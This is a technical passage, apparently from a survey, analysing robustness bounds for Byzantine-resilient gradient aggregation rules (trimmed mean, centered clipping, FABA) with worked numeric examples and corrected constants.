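The ratio of V to σ² is also limited when σ² is measured on the actual messages rather than on the distribution they are drawn from. R messages can vary in at most R − 1 independent directions, so V is at most R − 1 times the largest variance in any direction, however many parameters there are.

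The spectral norm is still useful for comparing rules, because some rules have errors of order √δ·σ without the factor √D. One is the estimator in *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019), a kind of trimmed mean that trims along every direction in space instead of only along the coordinate axes. The extra √D therefore comes from working by coordinate, not from trimming itself. Zhu and colleagues achieve a similar improvement with a filtering method, but its computation grows with D³, while that of the trimmed mean is roughly proportional to W·D. They note that faster versions could reduce the computation to about the same level.

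The distinction matters most when every coordinate contains independent noise. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, study workers who add such noise to hide their data from the server. They replace V with the spectral norm in the definition of robustness, and propose a rule that chooses the R messages whose largest variance along any direction is smallest, then averages them. This rule's κ is of order δ even under the stricter definition. For the coordinate-wise median, their bound on the combined error due to privacy and robustness has an extra factor of D.

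### The original analysis: workers with similar data

Yin and colleagues studied how close the trained model comes to the best one when all data come from the same distribution. They did not seek a bound that holds for every possible set of messages. Each of the W workers holds n data points, drawn independently from that distribution, and reuses them in every round. The server trims a fraction β of the values from each end, where δ ≤ β < 1/2.

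They also assume that the partial derivatives of the loss are *sub-exponential*, which means that large deviations from the mean are at least exponentially rare. If the expected loss is strongly convex (it curves upward everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola), then after enough rounds the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones is, with high probability, at most of order

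D/(1/2 − β) · (β/√n + 1/√(nW))

up to logarithms and constants that depend on the loss. The term 1/√(nW) is the ordinary sampling error of W workers with n data points each, and it would be there without any corruption. The term β/√n is the price of robustness: one worker's sampling error, 1/√n, multiplied by the trimmed fraction.

The sampling term and the robustness term are equal when β is 1/√W. With 100 workers holding 10,000 data points each, the sampling term is 0.001, and the robustness term reaches that size at β = 0.1. Trimming for fewer than ten corrupted workers therefore adds less to the bound than the sampling error.

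Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have an error below the order of δ/√n + √(D/(nW)). If β is a fixed multiple of δ, the trimmed mean has the best possible dependence on δ, n and W, up to logarithms. Its dependence on D is worse than in the lower bound, and they leave open how much of this gap is avoidable. One factor of √D comes from adding up the errors of the coordinates. Another comes from reusing data, which makes the parameters depend on the data, so the bound has to hold for all possible parameters at once.

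The robustness term is proportional to δ rather than √δ because large deviations are assumed to be rare. In the example with nine digits, a ninth of the honest workers were far from the rest in every coordinate, and the server lost their contribution. With sub-exponential derivatives, the values the server drops are only slightly more extreme than those it keeps. Zhu and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. Assuming only a bound on the spectral norm, they list an error for the trimmed mean of order √(δD/n + D²/(nW)), so the effect of corruption is again proportional to √δ. They give its breakdown point as 1/2 under this assumption too.

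Choosing β too large reduces accuracy even if few workers are corrupted. With δ = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 quadruples the robustness term and increases the factor 1/(1/2 − β) from 2.5 to 10. The coordinate-wise median has no β to set and needs only a milder assumption about the derivatives, but Yin and colleagues' bound for it has an additional term of order 1/n, which matters when each worker has little data. In their test with false labels, the trimmed mean with β set to the true corrupted fraction came within 0.3 percentage points of the median's accuracy of 87.2%.

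### When more data do not help

Both terms in Yin and colleagues' bound shrink as n grows, but heterogeneity does not. Wu and Shi show that heterogeneity can make honest workers' gradients differ even when the same parameters are best for every honest worker. Suppose a single parameter has a best value of 0, and two honest workers have the losses x²/2 and 3x²/2. At x = 2 their gradients are 2 and 6, because the second loss has three times the curvature. A corrupted third worker can send any number between 2 and 6, and the trimmed mean will return that number.

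Wu and Shi correct for curvature before trimming. Each honest worker divides its gradient by its own curvature, subtracts the result from the current parameter and sends the server this estimate of the best value. In the example, the honest workers send 2 − 2/1 = 0 and 2 − 6/3 = 0. Two of the three values are now 0, so the trimmed mean is 0 whatever the corrupted worker sends. If the losses are not exact parabolas, the remaining error is proportional to the square of the distance from the best value, so it is small once training is close to that value. In their simulations, they also trim five percentage points more from each end than the assumed corrupted fraction, up to a maximum of 40%.

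The correction works only if the honest workers share the same best parameters. If their data give them different best parameters, the corrected messages still differ. Wu and Shi prove that no server is then guaranteed to recover the honest average, even if every honest worker reports its own best parameters without error.

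## Centered clipping

Centered clipping limits how far each message can move the server's guess v at the honest mean. One update has the form

v ← v + (1/W) · Σ (yᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖yᵢ − v‖)

The sum runs over all W workers, and the last factor shortens any difference longer than the clipping radius τ to length τ. The server can repeat the update from the new v, but by default Karimireddy and colleagues do only one update per round, starting from the previous round's output.

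Suppose four honest workers send 1, 2, 4 and 5, so that ȳ = 3 and M = 2. A corrupted fifth worker sends either 100 or −100, and the server starts at v = 0. With τ = 5, the server leaves the honest differences unchanged and clips the corrupted one to 5 or −5, so it outputs 17/5 = 3.4 or 7/5 = 1.4.

| Radius τ | Output if worker 5 sends 100 | Output if worker 5 sends −100 | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
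| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 12.4 | −7.6 | 10.6 |

With τ = 1, every honest worker contributes exactly 1, so it makes no difference whether a worker sent 1 or 5. With τ = 50, the corrupted worker moves the output by 10 in either direction. (It would move a plain average by 20.)

### Three sources of error

Let e be the distance from the starting point v to the honest mean ȳ. The error after one update has three parts:

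1. The honest workers carry only a share 1 − δ of the weight, so they pull v only that share of the way to ȳ. This leaves an error of δe.
2. Each corrupted worker contributes a difference of length at most τ. Together they shift the result by at most δτ.
3. Clipping may shorten honest differences. This adds at most 1 − δ times the average length that the server cuts off.

A larger radius increases the second part and decreases the third. In the example with τ = 5, the server clips none of the honest messages, and the bound is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.6. The corrupted worker reaches this bound by sending −100, which pushes the result away from ȳ on the same side as the starting point.

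A very small radius turns the rule into something like a median. In the earlier example, six honest workers send +1 and five send −1. If τ is tiny and the server starts at 0, every message shifts v by the same distance, so v moves toward the majority's +1 at each step. After many steps v settles just short of +1, although the mean is about 0.09. With τ = 2, a single step from 0 gives the mean exactly.

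### Where the threshold of 0.1 comes from

Karimireddy and colleagues assume only that the expected squared distance between two honest messages is at most s². A single honest message can lie much farther out, so the server may have to clip some of them. Clipping moves a message at distance d from v by at most d²/τ. The error from clipping honest messages therefore falls in proportion to 1/τ, while the error from corrupted messages grows as δτ. The two balance when τ is of order s/√δ, and both are then of order √δ · s.

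Their proof uses such a radius, proportional to √((1 − δ)(3s² + B²)/δ), where B² bounds the expected squared error of the starting point. When δ = 0, the radius is infinite and the rule returns the plain average, as their definition of robustness requires.

The current version of the theorem covers δ up to 0.1. Each step multiplies the squared starting error by 9.7δ, apart from a constant factor in front, and a squared error of 4000δs² remains however many steps the server takes. An earlier version has a threshold of 0.15 and somewhat better constants. After l steps from a starting point v₀, the bound there is

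E‖v_l − ȳ‖² ≤ 2 · (6.45δ)^l · E‖v₀ − ȳ‖² + 1360 · δs²

The current proof splits the workers into two groups and allows for the corrupted fraction within a group to be 1.5 times the overall fraction. This lowers 0.15 to 0.1 and raises 6.45 to 9.7.

The threshold is δ ≈ 0.103, where the multiplier 9.7δ reaches 1. The bound shrinks only when δ is below this value.

The large constants have the same origin. In the earlier version, a single step leaves a squared error of at most 6.45δB² + 22δs² from the expected honest message. Repeating the step produces a geometric series, which reduces the bound to 22δs²/(1 − 6.45δ). This is about 32δs² at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.15 the denominator is only 0.0325, so the bound is 677δs², and the proof uses the constant 677 for every smaller δ too. Measuring the error from the actual honest mean instead of the expected message doubles the constant to about 1360.

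The resulting guarantee is very weak. A server that copied one honest worker's message would have an expected squared error of at most s². The bound 4000δs² is smaller than s² only if fewer than one worker in 4,000 is corrupted.

### A bound for every δ below one half

Peng and colleagues analyze a single step and measure disagreement by M, with no assumptions about probability. They assume that the starting point lies within M of ȳ and that the server sets

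τ = 2M · √((1 − δ)/δ)

They conclude that the rule is ρ-robust with ρ = √(24δ) if δ is below 1/2.

This threshold is not comparable with 0.1, although it is much higher. Like the earlier proof, Peng and colleagues' proof bounds the loss to honest messages and the pull of corrupted messages, then adds the two bounds. It never uses the condition δ < 1/2, and the same steps give ρ = 4.6 at δ = 0.9. The general limit of 1/2 does not apply because the theorem assumes a good starting point.

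The assumption about the starting point is stronger than the conclusion for most values of δ. If the server ignored all the messages and returned its starting point, the error would be at most M, so ρ would be 1. The bound √(24δ) reaches 1 at δ = 1/24, or about 4%. With one corrupted worker in ten, the bound is 1.55, so the step could make the result worse without contradicting the theorem. If all honest workers send the same message, M is zero, and the assumption holds only if the server starts from the exact answer.

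### A smaller radius gives 3δM

A short calculation improves the bound under the same assumption. Every honest message lies within M of ȳ, and ȳ lies within M of v, so every honest message lies within 2M of v. If the server sets τ = 2M, it clips no honest message. Only two sources of error remain:

- the starting point contributes at most δM;
- the corrupted messages contribute at most δ · 2M.

The error is therefore at most 3δM. With one corrupted worker in ten, this is 0.3M, compared with 1.55M from the published bound. The error bound after the step is smaller than the bound for the starting point as long as δ is below 1/3.

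Peng and colleagues' radius is at least 2M for every δ up to 1/2, so the server never clips an honest message with their choice either, and their proof allows for a loss that does not occur. The actual worst case with their radius is δM + δτ, which is 0.7M at δ = 0.1. The rest of the difference is due to the radius, which at δ = 0.1 is 6M, three times the 2M needed, and lets every corrupted worker add more error.

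The reasoning is close to Karimireddy and colleagues' sketch of clipping around zero at a known distance. They note that the squared error in the sketch is of order δ², which is better than the order δ that their definition requires. They also consider the sketch too simple because it bounds the length of each message instead of the distances between messages, and because it requires the bound to hold with certainty. The calculation above addresses the first problem by clipping around a nearby starting point. It still requires a bound that holds with certainty, since M is defined as the distance that no honest message exceeds.

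The choice of radius also affects the comparison with other rules. In Peng and colleagues' summary of training errors, centered clipping has a squared error of order δξ², while the trimmed mean and FABA have order δ²ξ² for small δ. But their general formula for this error, which is of order ρ²ξ², also gives order δ²ξ² for centered clipping when ρ = 3δ, provided the server starts within M of the honest mean in every round.

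### Repeating the step

The server can also start from a poor guess if it knows some bound e on the guess's error. Every honest message then lies within M + e of v, so τ = M + e leaves them all intact. After one step the error is at most

δe + δ(M + e) = 2δe + δM

If the server repeats this with the new, smaller bound in place of e, the bound approaches δM/(1 − 2δ). Suppose M = 1, δ = 0.2 and the first guess may be off by up to 100. The bound falls to 40.2 after one step, 16.3 after two and 0.34 after ten, and its limit is 1/3.

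The threshold of 1/2 matters here because the starting error shrinks only if 2δ is below 1. For δ up to 1/3, the limit equals Peng and colleagues' lower bound for any aggregator, and the earlier example with pairs at −1 and +1 shows that using M does not let a server beat that bound. The table gives the guaranteed error as a multiple of M. The three middle columns assume that the starting point is within M of ȳ.

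| δ | Published bound, √(24δ) | Worst case with the published radius | One step with τ = 2M | Limit of repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 2.19 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 2.68 | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 3.10 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

At δ = 0.4, the limit for repeated steps is larger than the bound after one step, because only the one-step bound assumes a good starting point.

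For small δ, this is better than the trimmed mean can do. In the example with nine honest workers who each hold one digit, a corrupted tenth worker could make the trimmed mean return zero, an error of 1/3. Suppose the server instead clips around v = 0, which is 1/3 away from the honest mean, with τ = M + 1/3 ≈ 1.28. Whatever the tenth worker sends, the error after one step is at most 0.16. This is less than half the length of the honest mean, so the update still points in a useful direction, and all nine digits contribute to it.

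A similar calculation works for the average squared distance V. A message at distance d from v loses d − τ if the server clips it, and d − τ is never more than d²/(4τ). The average of d² over the honest workers is exactly V + e². The three sources of error therefore add up to at most

δe + δτ + (1 − δ)(V + e²)/(4τ)

The best radius is τ = ½ · √((1 − δ)(V + e²)/δ), which gives the bound δe + √(δ(1 − δ)(V + e²)). Repeating the step lowers the bound to √(δ/(1 − 2δ)) · √V for every δ below 1/2. This equals both the lower bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for all rules and the exact worst case of the trimmed mean by this measure.

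So the 0.1 limit comes from one proof. A server can use centered clipping against any corrupted fraction below one half if it knows the spread of the honest messages and has a finite bound on its starting error. This calculation does not replace Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem, because it needs the value of V for the messages actually sent, while they assume only a bound on the expected spread. In some rounds the honest messages may be much farther apart than expected, and their proof relies on independence to control the effect.

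### The previous round as a starting point

The default starting point, the previous round's output, needs no outside information. How good it is depends on how well the server did in that round and on how far the honest mean has moved since. If the previous error was at most e and the mean has moved by at most Δ, the new starting error is at most e + Δ. With one step per round and a radius equal to M plus this starting error, the bound in the new round is 2δ(e + Δ) + δM. Over many rounds with the same M and Δ it settles at

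δ(M + 2Δ)/(1 − 2δ)

With δ = 0.2 and M = 1, a mean that moves by up to 0.5 per round raises the eventual bound from 0.33 to 0.67. Corrupted workers influence each starting point, but their accumulated influence stays bounded when δ is below 1/2.

Worker momentum makes Δ smaller. In Karimireddy and colleagues' version, each honest worker sends

m_new = (1 − β) · g + β · m_old

where g is its latest gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the average honest message moves by only a tenth of the distance between the old running average and the new average gradient. One clipping step per round may then be enough to keep up. Without momentum, the noise in small batches can make the honest mean jump from round to round.

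The original proof's analysis of a single step assumes that the starting point is statistically independent of the honest messages. The default does not satisfy this assumption when workers use momentum. With β = 0.9, nine-tenths of each message comes from the worker's previous message, which helped determine the starting point. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training converges with any aggregator that meets their definition in every round, but a single step meets it only if the starting point is close enough. The bounds in terms of M do not need independence because they hold for every possible set of messages.

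### Choosing the radius

Centered clipping is not ρ-robust if its radius τ does not depend on what the workers send. Suppose that all honest workers send the same vector and the server starts from that vector. Then M is zero, so ρ-robustness requires zero error, but a single corrupted worker can move the result by τ/W. The error is bounded, but not by a multiple of the spread. This is why τ depends on the spread in both published analyses, and why the bucketing paper does not count centered clipping among the agnostic rules.

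Overestimating M does less harm than underestimating it. If the server uses 2M instead of M, it still clips no honest messages, but the limit of repeated steps doubles. If it underestimates M, it shortens the messages of the workers farthest from the rest, such as the only worker with sevens.

In practice, Karimireddy and colleagues choose a radius τ and multiply it by 1 − β to adjust for momentum, reasoning that it should be proportional to the variance of the messages. Their theorem suggests a smaller reduction, because its radius is proportional to s, a typical distance. Momentum multiplies s² by about 1 − β, so it multiplies s by about √(1 − β). For β = 0.9, the theorem would reduce the radius to about a third of its original value, while their adjustment reduces it to a tenth.

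They also tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1000, each with one, three and five steps per round, on an image-recognition task in which 5 of the 25 workers were corrupted. The final accuracy varied little, even without momentum. That result is reassuring for the attacks they tested, but it is weak evidence about the worst case. With τ = 1000, five corrupted workers out of 25 can move the result by 200 in one step if they send long enough messages. With τ = 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.1 per step, so the server may need many rounds to follow a large change in the gradient.

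The server can also read a suitable radius off the messages if it knows the number of corrupted workers P. It computes each message's distance from v and sets τ to the R-th smallest of these distances, where R = W − P. The bound from the previous calculations still holds:

1. The R honest messages all lie within M + e of v, so the R-th smallest distance, τ, is at most M + e.
2. At most P messages lie farther away than τ. The server therefore shortens at most P honest messages, each by at most M + e − τ.
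3. The corrupted messages contribute at most τ each. Together with the loss to honest messages, this gives at most P(M + e − τ) + Pτ = P(M + e), or δ(M + e) after division by W.

Adding δe for the starting point gives 2δe + δM, the same bound as if the server had known M and e. The rule still needs a reasonable starting point, which the trimmed mean can supply with an error of at most √(δ/(1 − 2δ)) · M, or 0.35M at δ = 0.1. One clipping step reduces the bound to 0.17M and a second to 0.13M. In this form the rule needs no information about the spread, so the objection in the bucketing paper applies only to a radius that the server has to set from outside knowledge.

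### Clipping messages as they arrive

If the server sets the radius from the messages, it has to wait for all of them before it can clip any. With v and τ set in advance, it can process each message separately and add up the results. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use this in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* for asynchronous training, in which the server updates the model whenever a gradient arrives, without waiting for slow workers.

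A robust rule can process each message separately only if the server has side information, such as a starting point and a radius. Without it, the server would apply some fixed function f to each message and average the results. If all workers send the same vector x, the output is f(x), and a robust rule has to return x. This holds for every x, so f leaves every message unchanged and the rule is the plain average, which one corrupted worker can move anywhere.

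Otsuka and colleagues assume that no honest gradient is longer than a known number G. The server starts from the previous round's result, shortened to length G if it is longer. Every honest gradient then lies within 2G of the starting point, so clipping with a radius of 2G leaves them all unchanged. The argument is the same as for τ = 2M, but a bound on gradient length is easier to obtain than a bound on the gradients' spread, and it guarantees a usable starting point in every round.

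It also gives a weaker result. The starting point may be up to 2G from the honest mean, so the error after one step can be as large as δ(2G + 2G) = 4δG. This bound does not shrink as the honest workers' gradients get closer together. If those gradients all have length 0.01 and G is 1, one corrupted worker in a hundred can contribute 0.02 to the update, twice the length of an honest gradient.

Their full method, Throttle, clips each worker's first gradient in a round in this way and gives further gradients from the same worker rapidly decreasing weights, so that a fast attacker cannot flood the server. In tests on handwritten digits with 5 of 25 workers corrupted, it did well against most attacks. The exception was Empire, which builds its messages from the honest workers' latest gradients. Throttle reached about 60% accuracy against it, compared with 96% for a competing method that uses momentum.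 Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum and tuning the clipping radius would narrow the gap.

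## FABA

FABA needs neither a starting guess nor a clipping radius, because the server compares every message with the average of the messages themselves. Corrupted workers can distort that average, so the server corrects it gradually. It repeats two steps P times:

1. It averages all the messages that remain.
2. It deletes the message farthest from that average.

R messages then remain, and the server returns their mean.

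In an earlier example, three honest workers send 2, 3 and 4, and two corrupted workers send 100 and 391. The average of all five is 100, so a server that picks the message nearest the average picks the corrupted 100. FABA instead deletes 391, which is farthest from the average at a distance of 291. The average of the remaining four is 27.25, and 100 is now the farthest from it, so FABA deletes 100 too. The output is 3, the mean of the honest messages.

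The second averaging is essential. Without it, the server would delete the two messages farthest from the first average, which are 391 and then 2, at a distance of 98. It would keep 100 and return 35.7.

Xia and colleagues designed FABA for workers that hold random slices of the same data. If the batches are large enough, the honest gradients lie close together, and a false gradient has to lie far from them to do much harm. They also wanted to use more of the honest workers' computation than Krum, which returns a single gradient and discards the rest.

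The server computes one distance per remaining message in each round. With 100 workers, 40 of them corrupted, that makes 3,220 distances, so FABA needs far less computation than minimum diameter averaging. Xia, Tao and Li (2020), in *Defenses against Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Deep Neural Networks*, give the amount of computation as proportional to the number of workers. That is true if P stays fixed as W grows, but if the corrupted fraction stays fixed, the number of distances grows with W². They also propose a faster rule, VBOR, which removes outliers in a single pass, but find it less accurate because it may remove honest gradients. For networks without a server, Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, replace FABA's average with a weighted one.

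### A counter that stops one short

The original description of FABA is slightly inconsistent. In the text, Xia and colleagues repeat the deletion δW times and keep (1 − δ)W messages. In their pseudocode, a counter k starts at 1, and the server deletes messages only while k < δW. If δW is a whole number P, the loop deletes P − 1 messages, one fewer than in the text. The 2020 paper repeats this pseudocode.

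With one corrupted worker, the literal version deletes nothing and returns the plain average. With more, at least one corrupted message always remains, and one is enough to move the output arbitrarily far. Suppose eight honest workers send 0 and two corrupted workers send a million. The literal version deletes one of the millions and averages the remaining nine messages, which gives about 111,111. M is zero, so no ρ is large enough. Deleting the other million as well would make the output exactly 0.

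The slip does not change the number of deletions if δW is not a whole number and the server rounds it down. With 32 workers and an assumed fraction of 0.3, as in one of the 2019 experiments, δW is 9.6 and the loop runs nine times, which is enough for nine corrupted workers. Starting the counter at 0 fixes the problem. The proofs all assume P deletions.

### Two theorems with different thresholds

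Xia and colleagues assume only that δ is below 1/2. They prove that every message left at the end lies within M/(1 − 2δ) of the honest mean. (They write ε for M and α for δ.) The average of those messages lies within the same distance, so FABA is ρ-robust with

ρ = 1/(1 − 2δ)

Peng and colleagues prove a different constant, and only for δ below 1/3:

ρ = 2δ/(1 − 3δ)

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* gives an earlier bound with the same threshold of 1/3, and its definition of FABA requires the server to delete fewer than a third of the messages.

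The two constants are compatible because each is only an upper bound on the error. At δ = 0.1, the bound is 1.25M in the 2019 lemma and 0.29M in Peng and colleagues' result. At δ = 0.3, the 2019 bound is the smaller one, at 2.5M against 6M. Both bounds equal 2M at δ = 1/4.

The older bound is weak when corruption is rare. As δ goes to zero, it approaches M, while Peng and colleagues' bound goes to zero. With one corrupted worker in a thousand, the older bound is no better than a server could achieve by copying one honest worker. Xia and colleagues accept this because they assume M is small compared with the gradient, in which case each honest worker could train the model reasonably well alone. They leave workers with differing data for future work.

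Peng and colleagues write that FABA's training error explodes as δ approaches 1/3, though strictly it is their bound on the error that explodes. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, a later paper by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), still lists FABA's constant as of order δ/(1 − 3δ). But it also proves that if all honest workers send the same message and form a strict majority, FABA returns exactly that message. At δ = 0.4, therefore, FABA makes no error when M is zero, even though the listed constant gives no bound.

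That result alone would not rule out a breakdown at 1/3, because the ratio of error to M could still be unbounded when the honest workers disagree slightly, but the 2019 lemma does. The remaining questions are why the later proof stops at 1/3 and whether a single bound can both vanish for small δ and hold up to 1/2.

### When FABA deletes an honest message

Both proofs use the same condition for when FABA deletes an honest message. In any round where all the honest messages are still present, let u be the corrupted share of the remaining messages and l the distance between the honest mean ȳ and the mean of the remaining corrupted messages. The mean of all remaining messages lies on the line between these two points, ul from ȳ and (1 − u)l from the corrupted mean.

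Every honest message lies within M of ȳ and therefore within M + ul of the overall average. At least one corrupted message lies at least (1 − u)l from the overall average, because the members of a group cannot all be closer to a point than the group's own average is. So if (1 − u)l is greater than M + ul, FABA deletes a corrupted message. It can delete an honest one only if

l ≤ M/(1 − 2u)

If the corrupted workers' average is farther away than this distance, FABA deletes one of their messages. If they stay closer, FABA may delete honest workers' messages instead, but the corrupted workers can't pull the result very far.

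Xia and colleagues then wrongly say that once FABA deletes an honest message, all the remaining ones lie within l of ȳ. A single corrupted message can lie farther out than the corrupted average. Their final radius is still correct. FABA deletes the message farthest from the overall average, so if that message is honest, no other message is more than M + ul from that average. The overall average is itself ul from ȳ, so every message is within M + 2ul of ȳ. Given the limit on l, this is at most M/(1 − 2u), and u is at most δ as long as FABA has not deleted an honest message before.

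Peng and colleagues look at the *last* honest message that FABA deletes. They adapt the condition to a set from which some honest messages are already missing, and show that the final error is at most

2u/(1 − 2u) · M

where u is now the corrupted share at that late round. Earlier honest deletions may have raised this share well above δ. In the worst case all P corrupted messages are still there and little more than R messages remain in total, so u can be close to P/R, or δ/(1 − δ). Putting this value into the formula gives 2δ/(1 − 3δ).

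P/R reaches 1/2 at the threshold of 1/3. From there on, half of the messages remaining when FABA last deletes an honest one may be corrupted. The formula then divides by zero, and the condition no longer limits how far away the corrupted messages are.

When FABA first deletes an honest message, all the remaining messages are already close to the honest mean. FABA never adds a message back, so even if corrupted messages later become the majority, they can only affect which of these nearby messages it keeps.

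### A bound for every fraction below one half

The same calculation at the *first* honest deletion gives a bound without the threshold of 1/3. If FABA never deletes an honest message, its P deletions remove all the corrupted ones and the error is zero. Otherwise, just before FABA first deletes an honest message, all R honest messages and some number k of corrupted ones remain, so u = k/(R + k). Since k is at most P, u is at most δ, which is below 1/2. Let c be the average of these R + k messages.

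1. FABA is about to delete an honest message, so l is at most M/(1 − 2u).
2. The distance from c to ȳ is ul, which is at most uM/(1 − 2u).
3. The honest message that FABA deletes is at most M + ul from c. It is the farthest one, so every message lies within M + uM/(1 − 2u) of c, which equals (1 − u)M/(1 − 2u).
4. FABA deletes k messages from this round on, and R remain. The differences between the R + k messages and c add up to zero. The differences of the R survivors therefore add up to minus those of the k deleted messages, which is at most k(1 − u)M/(1 − 2u) in length.
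5. Division by R gives the distance from c to the final output. Since k/R = u/(1 − u), this distance is at most uM/(1 − 2u).
6. The distances in steps 2 and 5 add up to 2uM/(1 − 2u). This grows with u, and u is at most δ.

FABA is therefore ρ-robust for every δ below 1/2, with

ρ = 2δ/(1 − 2δ)

Because no rule can tolerate corruption in half the workers, FABA's breakdown point is exactly 1/2. FABA's steps use only distances and averages, so the constant does not depend on the number of parameters or workers.

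The new constant is equal to the one from 2019 minus 1, and it also follows from the 2019 lemma in a few lines. The final set contains R messages, as many as there are honest workers. If h corrupted messages survive, they have taken the places of exactly h honest ones. Each corrupted survivor is within M/(1 − 2δ) of ȳ, and each missing honest message is within M of it. The output therefore differs from ȳ by at most

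(h/R) · (M/(1 − 2δ) + M)

Since h is at most P and P/R = δ/(1 − δ), this is again at most 2δM/(1 − 2δ). Xia and colleagues bound the distance of every surviving message and then give the same bound for the average. They don't use the fact that, when corruption is rare, most survivors are honest and their differences from ȳ largely cancel.

The table gives the guaranteed error as a multiple of M.

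| δ | Xia and colleagues, 1/(1 − 2δ) | Peng and colleagues, 2δ/(1 − 3δ) | First honest deletion, 2δ/(1 − 2δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 6.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | no bound | 4.00 |
| 0.45 | 10.00 | no bound | 9.00 |

The new constant improves FABA's training error in Peng and colleagues' summary from order δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² to order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)².

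The improvement for small δ matters most when workers hold different data. An update points at least roughly in the right direction if its error is smaller than the length of ȳ. At δ = 0.1, the 2019 bound guarantees this only if M is less than 0.8 times the length of ȳ, while the new bound guarantees it if M is less than four times that length.

In the earlier example with nine honest workers who each hold one digit, M is about 2.8 times the length of ȳ. The new bound and Peng and colleagues' bound therefore both guarantee a useful direction here, but the 2019 bound does not. Suppose the corrupted tenth worker sends only zeros, the attack that made the trimmed mean return zero. Each honest message is 0.94 from the average of all ten, while the corrupted one is only 0.3 away, so FABA deletes an honest message and returns the average of the other eight and the zeros. Eight digits have the same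 weight as in the honest mean, and the ninth has none. The error is 0.11, or about 0.12M. But if the server always breaks ties the same way, it may delete the same worker's message in the next round too, and the model then learns nothing about that digit from the updates.

### Moderate lies do the most damage

Suppose three honest workers send −1, 0 and 0, so that ȳ = −1/3 and M = 2/3, and two corrupted workers both send 2.9. The average of all five messages is 0.96. The message −1 is 1.96 away from it and each 2.9 is 1.94 away, so FABA deletes −1. The remaining messages, 0, 0, 2.9 and 2.9, are all equally far from their average of 1.45. If the server breaks the tie against the honest workers, it deletes a 0 and returns (0 + 2.9 + 2.9)/3 = 1.93. The error is 3.4M, under a bound of 4M.

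The attack also works without the tie. If one honest worker sends −0.01 instead of 0, that message is slightly farther from the second average than 2.9 is, so FABA deletes it and still outputs 1.93.

If the corrupted workers send a larger value, 4, the average of all five is 1.4. The 4s are 2.6 from that average and −1 is 2.4 from it, so FABA deletes one 4 and then the other, and returns exactly the honest mean. The outcome changes at a value of 3, as the following table shows. Ties are decided against the honest workers.

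| Both corrupted workers send | FABA returns | FABA's error | Error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.5M | 0.8M |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.5M | 1.4M |
| 2.9 | 1.93 | 3.4M | 1.9M |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0 | 2.6M |
| 100 | −0.33 | 0 | 60M |

For the moderate values, FABA does worse than the plain average because it deletes honest messages and keeps both false ones. Its advantage is that the attackers cannot increase the damage by sending larger values. They are assumed to know all the honest messages, so they can calculate how large their values can be before FABA deletes them.

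The example also shows where the late-deletion proof fails. When FABA deletes an honest message for the last time, two of the four remaining messages are corrupted, so u is 1/2 and the formula 2u/(1 − 2u) has no finite value. The error is still bounded, because the corrupted workers had to send values below 3 to get −1 deleted.

With fewer corrupted workers, an attack can come arbitrarily close to the bound. In the earlier example, eight honest workers send 0 and a ninth sends 9, so ȳ = 1 and M = 8. Suppose a corrupted tenth worker sends −8.9. The average of all ten is 0.01, the 9 is slightly farther from it than −8.9 is, and FABA deletes the 9. The output is −8.9/9 = −0.99, an error of 0.249M when the bound is 0.25M. The honest mean is +1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. If only the ninth worker has sevens, the corrupted worker has replaced that worker's contribution with a false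 one.

The same construction works for any δ up to 1/3. P honest workers send the same value, at a distance M to one side of ȳ, and the other honest workers all send the value on the other side that keeps the honest mean at ȳ. The corrupted workers send a value on that side too, just under M/(1 − 2δ) from ȳ. FABA then deletes the first P honest workers' messages one after another, and the error approaches 2δM/(1 − 2δ). The constant therefore can't be improved for these fractions, and FABA's worst error is exactly twice the lower bound for any rule.

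Above 1/3 the construction fails, because more than half of the honest workers cannot all lie M to the same side of their own mean. The error can still get close to the bound. Suppose 50 of 101 workers are corrupted, one honest worker sends −50 and the other fifty send 1, so ȳ is 0 and M is 50. If all the corrupted workers send 5,000, FABA first deletes −50. Fifty 1s and fifty 5,000s remain, at equal distances from their average. If FABA breaks the tie by deleting a 1, the corrupted workers are in the majority, and every later deletion removes another 1. The output is about 4,902, or 98 times M, while the bound is 100 times M.

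So FABA's error itself grows near δ = 1/2, not just the bound proved for it. Minimum diameter averaging does not have this problem.

### Choosing the number of deletions

All these bounds assume that the server deletes exactly P messages, but P is usually a guess. If the server deletes too few, a corrupted message can survive at any distance, just as with the literal pseudocode. If it deletes too many, it must delete some honest messages even when the corrupted workers are far away, but the error stays bounded.

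Suppose the server deletes q messages, where q is at least P, and let δ′ = q/W. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof still hold at the first honest deletion. Only the number of later deletions changes, and the bound becomes

(δ + (1 − δ) · δ′/(1 − δ′)) · M/(1 − 2δ)

When δ′ = δ, the bound is 2δM/(1 − 2δ), as before. With one corrupted worker in ten, it is 0.25M for one deletion, 0.41M for two and 0.61M for three. If none of the ten workers is corrupted, two deletions can still cause an error of up to 0.25M.

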